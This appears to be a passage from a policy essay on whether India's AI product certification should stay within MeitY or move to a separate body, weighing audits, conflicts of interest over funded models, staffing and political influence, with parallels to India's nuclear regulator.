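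Audits for Parliament can find patterns that no single appeal would reveal. In Gujarat, many of the false readings fell just inside the legal limit, where they looked good enough without attracting attention. CAG could check AI certificates for a similar pattern, such as unusually many products scoring 99.0% or 99.1% on a test with a 99% pass mark. It could also check whether products built on funded models had shorter waits or were allowed to retest more often than other products with similar scores. With only 20 funded models, this comparison might detect only blatant favouritism.

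An audit also works only if someone acts on it. India's Comptroller and Auditor General criticised the nuclear regulator's legal status in 2012, and Parliament changed it 13 years later. A bill to replace the regulator had gone to Parliament in 2011, but it lapsed when the lower house's term ended in 2014.

### What separation would cost

MeitY could fairly argue that it knows more about AI than any other part of the Indian government. It already has STQC's laboratories and CERT-In's security specialists, and its officials talk to developers every week. A new body would compete with the ministry for a few hundred experts, and in its first years might have nobody able to question a developer's claims. It would then depend on the industry for knowledge, which is one of the main routes to capture.

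The ministry also has political influence. An American developer deciding whether to hand over a model without safeguards will take a request from India's IT minister more seriously than one from an agency it has never heard of. A small independent body is easy to underfund, and the American testing centre is weak for lack of money even though it is part of a government department.

Parliament could partly answer the staffing objection by moving STQC's AI testers to the new body, much as Congress moved the nuclear regulators. Experience after Three Mile Island suggests that the testers would bring some of the ministry's outlook with them. Their knowledge may justify accepting this, especially if the new body also hired doctors, security researchers and people from patients' groups who had never worked in AI promotion.

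MeitY's political influence is easier to share with a separate certification body. MeitY could keep negotiating with foreign developers for access to their models, while the separate body tested them and decided on certificates. The ministry would have no vote on the result and would learn it at the same time as the applicant.

A cheaper compromise would keep certification in MeitY but send any product built on a model the ministry funded to an outside certifier. MeitY would still judge those products' competitors, and refusing to certify the Pune company's assistant would help a rival built on Sarvam's model. To avoid this conflict, the ministry would also have to send out every product that competes with a funded one. The 20 proposals include general language models and specialised ones for health care, so MeitY would have few important applications left to certify.

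If India nevertheless started certification inside the ministry because it could begin sooner there, the law should set a date on which the ministry's power to certify ends, perhaps three years after the first certificate. Without an end date, a temporary arrangement could last a long time, as it did for India's nuclear regulator, which went 42 years without statutory status.
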